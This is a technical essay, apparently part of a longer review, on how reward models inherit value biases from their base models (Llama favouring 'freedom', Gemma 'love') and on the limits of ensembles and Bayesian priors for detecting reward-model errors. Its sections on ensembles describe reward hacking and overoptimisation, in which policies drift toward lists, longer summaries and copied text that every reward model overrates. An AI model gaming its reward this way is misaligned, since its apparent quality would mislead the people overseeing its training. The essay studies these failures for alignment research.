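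On prompts for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is important because a model that gave agency words high scores whatever the prompt would show the same difference on both kinds of prompt.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time.

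The evidence for other values is less clear. With a second dictionary, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a tendency to rank those words higher whatever the prompt asks.

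### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency nouns higher for the positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed for the negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed this pattern.

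The researchers also compared the two models over the whole vocabulary. The formula for a log-probability reward model, with Gemma as the reference and Llama as the trained model, gives the reward function that would turn Gemma into Llama through RLHF. In its raw form this reward is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and the other gives it 10⁻¹², the log-ratio is 13.8. The researchers therefore weight each log-ratio by the token's average probability:

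score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The junk token's score is now practically zero, while a token that rises from 10% to 30% scores 0.22.

"Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models (Llama with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally widened as the models grew.

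The match between probabilities and rewards does not explain how the preference gets into the rewards, because a scalar-head reward model replaces the layer that computes next-token probabilities with a head that starts from random weights. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work on the models' internal representations.

### Training on identical comparisons

Released reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own in pairs. For each pair, they started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both models with the same settings for two passes through the same data. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Other pairs were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

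In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps of 16 comparisons each. The Gemma-based model then raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap narrowed over the first four checkpoints, or about 64,000 comparisons, then levelled off without closing.

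The final gap depended on the amount of data but little on its source. For this pair of base models, mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. Each run made two passes over its data, so the runs with more data also trained for longer. In the Skywork runs, the gap hardly changed during the second pass, which suggests that new comparisons matter more than extra training steps.

Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. During the Skywork run, the gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow and may have widened, and a gap remained after 106,000 comparisons.

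Other researchers trained the models that used the largest dataset in the comparison. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that keeps the base model's language head, which predicts the next token, alongside the reward head. Both heads read the same hidden representation. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.01, trains the model to retain its ability to generate text. The "love" and "freedom" models in the first example are both from this series. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models of this kind even after training on more than 630,000 preference comparisons.

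The regulariser could explain why so much data did not close the gap, because it penalises changes to the representations that the reward head takes as input. No matching pair of models was trained on the same data without the regulariser, so Christian and colleagues treat this explanation as a possibility. Their own training method may also have preserved some of the bias. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how the representations can change because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Training all the weights might reduce the gap with less data.

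### Why the gap closes slowly

The calculations for a linear head suggest one way the bias could arise. Random heads have no preference between "freedom" and "love" on average, whatever the base model. The preference appears once training begins, because every comparison also changes the scores of responses that resemble the compared ones. If Llama represents "freedom" as similar to the kind of answer that labellers choose, and Gemma represents "love" that way, the same comparisons will favour "freedom" in the Llama reward model and "love" in the Gemma one. This would be consistent with the gap already being wide at the first checkpoint. A direct test would be to score the words with many random heads before training and check that no consistent preference appears.

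The later narrowing resembles the way data outweigh a prior in Bayes' rule. Suppose that one reward model starts with "freedom" 1 point above "love" and another with it 1 point below, and that each starting belief has a standard deviation of 1. A direct comparison of two responses with nearly equal rewards carries 1/4 of a unit of information, on a scale where the starting belief carries 1. After m direct comparisons, the original gap of 2 points has therefore shrunk to about

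2 / (1 + m/4).

Four direct comparisons halve the gap. But preference datasets mostly compare long answers to practical requests, and few of these comparisons bear on whether freedom is better than love. If one comparison in 10,000 is as informative as a direct one, halving the gap would take 40,000 comparisons. The gap would be about 1.5 points after 13,000 comparisons and 0.55 after 106,000.

On this account, the prior is weak and lasts because few comparisons in the data test it. A developer could change this particular preference with a small number of relevant comparisons. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) illustrates how much relevance can matter. A reward model trained on 5,000 of the researchers' own comparisons predicted held-out choices from the same source with 73.4% accuracy, while the same model trained on 90,000 comparisons from another source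 reached only 68.6%.

The formula predicts that the gap will keep shrinking, so it does not explain why the gap levelled off in the Skywork runs or why Qwen's did not narrow. Those results are possible only if part of the difference lies in directions that the comparisons do not constrain at all. Comparisons on other subjects are also not guaranteed to move two reward models closer together.

### What one-word answers can show

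Reward models are trained on conversations, which are very different from one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Scores on such unusual inputs can depend heavily on the wording. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on moral questions. On one set of questions, their accuracy was between 42% and 59% with a fixed format that did not fit the task well, and between 69% and 79% with an instruction that matched the task. The agency and communion study reduces the risk that its results depend on wording by using 54 prompts, but they are all variations on one question.

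In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, using complete responses. They measured how probable 4,800 responses to real users' prompts were under each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To isolate each model's own style, they subtracted the typical value for the other nine. They then checked whether five reward models gave higher scores to responses in a particular model's style.

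The reward models did show weak preferences of this kind, in both directions. On average, a language model's style accounted for about 1% of the variance in how a reward model ranked the responses, although individual language models accounted for 4% to 16%. A reward model may inherit these preferences from its base model, but it could also learn to favour a familiar style from preference datasets, which contain many responses from the same model families.

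Fein and colleagues also compared reward models that share a training pipeline but have different base models. The table shows two of their measures for three reward models of similar size. The first is how often the reward model switches to a wrong answer when the user suggests it, on questions the model gets right without the suggestion. The second is the correlation between how much confidence the reward model prefers an answer to express and whether it picks the correct answer.

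| Training pipeline | Base model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

The pipeline affected agreement with users much more than the base model did. For confidence, the two Llama-based models were closer to each other than the two Skywork models were. The base model's influence therefore depends on the trait, and a large effect on one-word value judgements does not imply an equally large effect on other traits.

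### Biases that all the models share

Comparing reward models reveals only their relative biases. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Llama-based models therefore also favour communion at the top of the ranking, but less strongly. Even if training closed this gap completely, both kinds of model might still score these words wrongly.

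Measuring an absolute bias requires human judgements of the same items. Christian and colleagues (2025) used data from a website where more than 12,000 people had compared pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Visitors to the site ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the reward models was 320th. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The visitors are not a representative sample, so they may account for some of the difference. But because the reward models agree more with each other than with the visitors, they could well share a bias.

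Reward models may share a bias toward common words. Eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common words as answers to the "greatest thing" prompt. This is partly because positive words are more common in English, but the effect remained in five models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. They suggest that the base models' knowledge of which words are common carries over into the reward.

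It is also unclear how much of the inheritance comes from pretraining. Developers usually start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learnt from examples of good answers and often from human preferences. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that during this later training of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, fine-tuning on example answers generally established the values the models expressed, and preference training rarely changed them much. The agency and communion split already exists in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source. But the reward models in the controlled experiment all started from instruction-tuned versions, so it does not show how much each stage contributes.

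### From reward models to policies

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar persistence in language models trained with RLHF. The paper studies situations in which honesty and kindness conflict. For example, someone asks a speaker for an opinion of a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five. The language model then chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

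The researchers interpreted the answers using a model of polite speech from cognitive science. In this model, a speaker chooses an utterance by the same softmax rule as the expert in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The utility of each utterance is a weighted sum of three goals: informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. They inferred the weights from the language model's choices, starting from a uniform prior.

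Researchers trained eight models, one for every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two preference datasets and two training methods. The methods were PPO with a separate reward model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself as a log-probability reward model. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing the listener than Llama did with both datasets and both methods. The choice of dataset also had an effect, but it did not eliminate the difference between the two base models.

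The PPO results show the influence of a prior over responses rather than a prior over reward functions. Both base models were trained against the same reward model, so any lasting difference between them must come from the policies' starting points and the training that followed. With DPO, the influences of the two priors are hard to separate because the policy and the reward model are the same network.

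Consistent with this distinction, the inferred balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project converged to about 0.7 in all four PPO models. Under DPO, Qwen stayed close to 1, which is fully honest, and Llama remained lower. The PPO policies may have become similar because they shared a reward model. Murthy and colleagues advise caution in comparing the methods, because they trained for a single pass and the reward model had learnt from parts of the same two datasets.

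In ordinary RLHF, the policy and the reward model can get their priors from the same base model. A Llama-based policy trained against a Llama-based reward model starts out tending to answer "freedom" and then receives a higher reward for doing so. The KL penalty adds to the effect by keeping the policy near its starting point.

### Why developers want the inheritance

A reward model needs most of what it inherits from its base language model in order to work. Each comparison label carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 labels carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as 2,000 words of plain text. That is far too little to teach a network English, arithmetic and how to recognise a good explanation. Pretraining supplies these abilities, so the comparisons only have to indicate which qualities people prefer among those the network already represents.

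In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a language model to continue texts in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reduced the need for data further by training the model on a large set of other preference data between pretraining and the final comparisons, which amounts to choosing a better implicit prior.

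*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether inherited representations help reward models judge the behaviour of an agent trained by imitation. Some reward models used the agent's own representations of its observations, and others used random projections of the same observations. Those using the agent's representations were more accurate at every number of comparisons tested.

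Some base models also make much better reward models than others. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same small dataset. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. *BaseReward* (2025) found similarly large differences in reward models that judge images as well as text. On one benchmark, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one built on InternVL3-8B.

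Instruction tuning contributed much of the benefit. When Ahrabian and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, their reward model scored 72.9 on RewardBench. When they started from a version that another group had fine-tuned on example answers, it scored 84.2, and most of the gain was on safety and difficult chat comparisons. The score fell to 80.2 when they started from a version that had also gone through that group's later training on preferences and automatically checked answers.

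A reward model gets useful knowledge and unwanted preferences from the same base-model representations, so a method that protects one may protect the other. Yang and colleagues' regulariser is meant to help reward models generalise by preserving what the base model can do, but the models trained with it still differ widely on agency and communion. Benchmark accuracy would not reveal these differences, because the reward model that prefers "love" and the one that prefers "freedom" both score well for their size on RewardBench.

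## Whether disagreement between reward models reveals their errors

A developer with both of those reward models could see that they rank the words differently without asking anyone about love or freedom. An ensemble uses such differences systematically. It consists of several reward models trained for the same task with some source of variation, and the variance of their scores for a response serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

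*RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models. The members usually differ in their random seeds, and sometimes each also trains on its own random resample of the comparisons (bootstrapping). For example, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each on resampled data and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

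Developers can use disagreement between reward models to choose which comparisons to send to labellers. They can also lower the reward for responses that the models score differently, so that the policy gains less from a mistake that only one model makes.

### Individual and shared errors

In the earlier example with three responses, nobody compared response C with anything, so the data do not determine its score. If five reward models score C at −3, −1, 0, 2 and 4, the spread shows that each score is a guess. If they all score C at 3, the agreement could come from an implicit prior that the five networks share, even though it makes the score look well determined.

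Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra behind this problem. With all scores on a common scale, the score that model j gives a response is

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and u_j is an error specific to model j. If these errors are independent and J models are averaged, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

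expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Suppose five models have a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their scores typically differ by only 0.18, but their average score is off by about 1. Now suppose five other models have no shared error and individual errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their scores differ five times as much, but their average score is off by only 0.45.

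Disagreement between reward models therefore indicates how wrong their average is only if the errors they share are small, or if those errors tend to be large on the same responses as the errors specific to each model. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles of reward models that all started from one pretrained language model. Each member had its own randomly initialized head, and all its weights were trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member either counted a given comparison twice or ignored it, with equal probability.

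The first experiment tested whether disagreement could identify useful comparisons to label. An algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one whose outcome the ensemble's members disagreed about most, and looked up the human choice. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate on new comparisons than one trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen at random. Picking the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50% did not help either.

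This was surprising because Christiano and colleagues had reported in 2017 that a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of their simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Their reward networks started from random weights rather than a pretrained model.

The failure could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor selection rule, or a dataset in which all comparisons are about equally informative. To test the uncertainty estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of the labels, and measured how far each ensemble prediction was from the first model's probability.

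The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value reported. If both quantities followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Much of the benefit of adding members to an ensemble comes from measuring the variance of their scores more precisely. If scores are Gaussian, the standard error of a variance estimate is 100% of the true variance with three members and 22% with 42. Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that ensembles of thousands of members might be good enough. Ensembles that large would remove most of the remaining 22% but would not reveal any error that all members share.

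The test may even be too favourable to the ensembles. A reward model produced the artificial labels, so any mistake it shared with an ensemble did not count as an error.

### Why good calibration did not help

Gleave and Irving also found that the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation because calibration concerns averages over many comparisons, while choosing what to label requires finding the individual comparisons the model gets wrong.

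Suppose that in half of all comparisons 90% of people prefer the first summary, and in the other half people are evenly split. A model that always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated, because people choose the first summary 70% of the time overall. Yet each prediction is off by 20 percentage points. If all the members of an ensemble predict 70% every time, the ensemble is also calibrated and its members never disagree, even though every prediction has this error.

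Aleatoric uncertainty adds to the difficulty because it varies a lot between comparisons in the summarisation data, and Gleave and Irving judge that it is often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. That could explain why choosing comparisons with predictions near 50% did not help.

They suspect that the members disagreed too little because they all started from the same pretrained model. If so, developers face a tradeoff, because staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons but also keeps the members alike.

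Resampling the data did not significantly improve the uncertainty estimates. One possible reason is that any pattern present in every comparison is also present in every resample. In the two-feature example, the preferred answer is always both better and longer, so each member would still learn to reward length.

### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues could test this suspicion because they pretrained their own language models. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they trained five models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds to get the 25 reward models described earlier, which were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

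The reward models disagreed about responses chosen for their high scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With the largest reward models and 64 candidate summaries, this raised the average reward from 0.67 to 2.88, as scored by the selecting model. The chosen summaries averaged 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model but a different fine-tuning seed, and 2.35 under those with a different pretraining seed.

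About 11% of the apparent improvement disappeared with a new fine-tuning seed, and about 24% with a new pretraining seed. Two reward models that shared a pretraining seed picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two that did not. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement between the reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed.

These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model hides uncertainty. They also show that ordinary ensembles, which vary only the fine-tuning seed, underestimate how much the reward depends on chance.

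More varied ensembles also selected better responses. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one from the same language model.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
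| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every model size, varying the pretraining seed across an ensemble improved on a single model by more than twice as much as varying the fine-tuning seed. But an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did only about as well as a single model with 3 billion.

The larger reward model that judged the summaries was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on this data, to compare responses. PaLM 2 also preferred the summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining seeds. For dialogue, it showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, although both beat single models.

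### Mistakes that every member shares

Using an ensemble of reward models pretrained with different seeds reduced overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving, but did not eliminate it. When one of the smallest summarisation reward models supplied the reward alone, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.01 lowered a larger model's average rating of the policy from −0.40 to −1.78. With an ensemble of five such models, each pretrained with a different seed, the rating fell from −0.37 to −0.82.

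Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific changes in the policies' responses, using reward models with 770 million parameters. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. The same happened with three of the five ensemble members when each was used alone. A simple difference in how often lists appeared in preferred and rejected responses therefore cannot explain why the reward models favoured them.

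The other changes exaggerated weak patterns in the data or took advantage of the task. Labellers slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more from the post. After training against the ensemble, summaries were about twice as long, and so was the longest passage they copied. In another task, the reward depended on whether a summary was consistent with its source. The policies learnt to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less room for inconsistency.

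Averaging the members could not prevent these changes, because every member rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where policy optimisation moves responses.

The two-feature example shows how this can happen even when disagreement grows with distance. Heads with a starting spread of s = 0.1 are trained on a comparison in which the better answer is also longer. If two answers are equally good but one is 10 units longer, the heads favour the longer one by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45. At 100 units, both figures are ten times as large, at 100 points and 4.5. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average would still leave a reward that rises steadily with length.

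Optimisation also seeks out the largest errors, so even small shared errors can matter. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound for best-of-K selection. If the average's error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, then its score for the chosen response exceeds the true quality by at most

√(2v × log K)

on average, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.83 for four candidates and 1.44 for 64. Adding members reduces v only until the individual errors have averaged out, and v can never fall below the variance of the shared error.

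*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models are unbiased, a policy trained on an ensemble of n of them approaches the best possible policy at a rate of 1/√n. Using four times as many models would halve the bound on the remaining loss. The paper adds that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors, which limit how much an ensemble can recover.

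### More favourable results with artificial labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model to define true quality and to label comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and checked whether optimising against the smaller models also raised the gold score.

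Ensembles almost always beat single reward models. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, two cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores led to no overoptimisation, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation with these noisy labels. Coste and colleagues report that the cautious methods improved best-of-n performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

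Both studies found that ensembles help, but they differ on how much of the problem remains. One possible reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices, which may depend on qualities that a reward model represents poorly. Another is that the gold model in the other study is itself a neural network, so its judgements may be easier for small networks to imitate.

A gold model also makes some errors impossible to detect. If the gold model gives too much reward for lists, the small models will learn to do the same, and a policy that writes only lists will count as a success. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect, with PaLM 2 detecting more reward hacking than the judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

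The training procedures also differed. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and the KL divergence during a training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the reference model, so it may not have exploited the reward model's errors as fully as a converged policy would.

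### Ten reward heads on one network

Other work measures how much reward models disagree when they differ only by chance. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan used ten reward models with the same data and settings to score one correct answer to a question about who created Superman. The scores varied widely.

The ten models are not fully independent, because they share all their weights except those in their reward heads. The researchers first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one reward head on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained the heads for half a pass through the data. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ten heads have 20,480 in total.

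*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from about 3 to 14, and calls this substantial disagreement. However, much of this variance does not affect preferences, because it comes from the arbitrary constants that comparisons leave undetermined.

The heads' random starting weights are a likely source of these constants. A linear head is trained on differences between representations, so any component that all representations share cancels out. The head's random weight on that component therefore hardly changes, and it adds the same amount to every score that head gives. The raw variance may largely reflect the spread of the starting weights.

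Taking the variance of the difference between two responses' rewards removes such constants. The table gives the average of each measure for the four parts of RewardBench, with rewards on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred response's reward | Variance of the difference between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
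| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the rewards of the two responses varied independently and equally across heads, the variance of their difference would be twice the raw variance, or about 8.4 for chat. The measured value is 2.37 for chat and close to zero for reasoning. Most of the raw variance therefore comes from some heads scoring both responses high and others scoring both low. Raw variance is also misleading for comparing types of prompt, because it is higher for reasoning than for chat even though the heads' differences are far more consistent on reasoning.

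Banerjee and colleagues are right that the remaining variance rules out constant shifts as the whole explanation. But this variance does not show how often the heads prefer different responses. If three heads prefer the same response by 4, 5 and 6 points, the variance is 1. If they give differences of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the variance is only 0.01, but two of the heads prefer opposite responses. A developer can check whether the heads disagree about preferences by comparing the spread of the differences with their average, or by counting how often the heads rank the responses in a different order.

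Even disagreement between heads on one network can be useful. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a shared Llama model and gave rewards with high variance across heads less weight in policy training. A separate reward model served as the true reward. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the probability of ending up worse than the reference policy was 28% to 64% with ordinary rewards, depending on how far the policy could move, and 5% to 7% with the weighted rewards. A smaller policy benefited much less, and only when it could move further from the reference.

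The method's theory assumes that the heads' scores vary around the true reward, and so share no error. The method also needs enough heads to estimate the variance. In one simulation, ignoring the variance led to a worse policy 3.4% of the time. Using a variance estimate from five members reduced this to 2.3%, but an estimate from three members raised it to 5.2%. Small ensembles like the one in *Pessimism's Paradox* may therefore give unreliable variance estimates even when the members' errors are independent.

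### Models from different families

An ensemble could also combine reward models built on different companies' language models, which differ in architecture and pretraining data. Such an ensemble would reveal the disagreement over "freedom" and "love" between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, which varying the seed on a single base model probably would not. But it would miss any bias that all its members share. In Christian and colleagues' tests of ten reward models from these two families, the models' word rankings matched each other more closely than they matched the human ranking.

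Afrin and Shihab measured how independent such models are, using five reward models from three families. They express the result as an effective number of members,

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Four members with independent errors count as four, and four with identical errors count as one. The panel of four in their experiment had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth less than two independent ones.

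This estimate may be too pessimistic because the researchers used another reward model, from the Llama family, as a stand-in for true quality. Whenever the stand-in is wrong, every member appears to make the same error in the opposite direction. If four members have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.25, their effective size is 2.3. A stand-in with independent errors, also with a variance of 1, would raise the measured correlation to 0.63 and lower the estimated effective size to 1.4. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible stand-ins from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

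The maths problems also have answers that can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing the solution with the highest average score across all five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single model, but it still failed on most of the problems that had a correct solution. Combining the models reduced inflated scores more than it improved the choice of solution.

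The experiment does not show whether mixing families is better than using one, because the first test had no mixed pair to compare with its two single-family pairs. Afrin and Shihab also cite 2025 work by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues documenting correlated failures across large model families. Comparing models from different families therefore seems likely to reveal some errors that comparing different seeds does not, but there is little evidence on how many.

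### What agreement can mean

If two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one of them must be wrong about which is better, but they can also agree and both be wrong.

Suppose five reward models all score a long answer 2 points higher than a short one. The models may be correct because people prefer the long answer by that amount, or people may like both answers equally and all five models may overvalue length by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error from the scores alone therefore requires a further assumption about the errors.

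Agreement between reward models is better evidence that they learnt a preference from the data when the comparisons test that preference directly. If thousands of labellers compared long and short answers of equal quality, five models that agree about length have probably learnt what people prefer. But if length and quality always rose together in the data, agreement about length is more likely to come from a shared implicit prior.

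Disagreement between reward models is also less likely to reveal errors that come from something the models share. Disagreement between ten reward heads on one frozen network cannot reveal an error in the network's representations. Models with different pretraining seeds can reveal errors that depend on the seed, but they still share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of human comparisons. Even models from different families will learn the same mistake if their labellers all prefer confident answers to correct ones.

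To find shared errors, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements or answers that a program can check. Labellers would miss these errors if they saw only the responses that the members dispute, so some of the labelling budget should go to responses that every member scores highly. The most useful ones come from a policy that has already trained against the ensemble, because optimisation makes shared errors more common. Half of the dialogue policy's answers were lists, a pattern that the ensemble's scores did not reveal but that a labeller would probably have noticed after reading ten answers.

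## Placing an explicit prior on part of the reward model

Ensembles measure uncertainty indirectly, through the variation that different random seeds or pretraining runs produce. Developers can measure it more directly by stating a prior over rewards and using Bayes' rule to compute how far the comparisons narrow it.

Placing an explicit prior on a whole reward model is impractical. For a network with 8 billion weights, the covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution over the weights would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries. Current methods therefore put a prior on a small part of the model, or on something it outputs, and either freeze the rest or train it as usual.

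### A Gaussian prior on the reward head

The simplest method treats the reward head as a Bayesian linear model. Developers freeze the base model, which fixes each response's hidden representation h, and put a prior only on the head's weights u. The version in *RewardUQ* has four steps.

1. State the prior. Each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
2. Find the posterior mode, the head that minimises the summed Bradley-Terry loss plus (λ/2)|u|².
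3. Measure how sharply this total curves around the mode, using the matrix of its second derivatives, the Hessian: H = λI + Σ w × d dᵀ. The sum runs over the comparisons, d is h_chosen − h_rejected, and w is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the labeller's choice.
4. Replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the mode with covariance H⁻¹. This is the Laplace approximation. The reward of a new response then has mean u·h and variance hᵀH⁻¹h.

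Each comparison adds curvature only along its own difference d. It adds most when the model gives both options equal probability, since w is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.01 at p = 99%. In directions that no comparison covers, the curvature is still λ and the variance is still the prior variance.

In the example with two features, quality and length, a labeller preferred an answer whose features exceeded the other answer's by d = (1, 2). With λ = 1, the posterior mode is (0.24, 0.47). The reward of a short good answer minus that of a long poor one has a mean of −0.71 and a standard deviation of 2.04, so the short good answer has a 36% chance of having the higher reward. This is close to the 34% from the exact calculation.

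As with ensembles, the variance of a single reward includes arbitrary constants that cancel in the difference between two rewards, so it is better to compute the variance from the difference between the two representations, h − h′. *RewardUQ* instead gives each response its own interval and compares the upper end of one with the lower end of the other. Two responses with almost identical representations then get widely overlapping intervals, although their rewards are almost certainly equal under the model.

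Other simplifications make the prior harder to interpret as a stated belief. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors w, which are never above 0.25, so it treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Its formula for the mode averages the loss over the comparisons, while its formula for H sums over them. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the mode implies a prior standard deviation of 0.04 for each weight, while the covariance implies a prior standard deviation of 10. *RewardUQ* chooses λ by performance on validation data, so λ is more a tuning setting than a belief about rewards.

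### Letting more of the network vary

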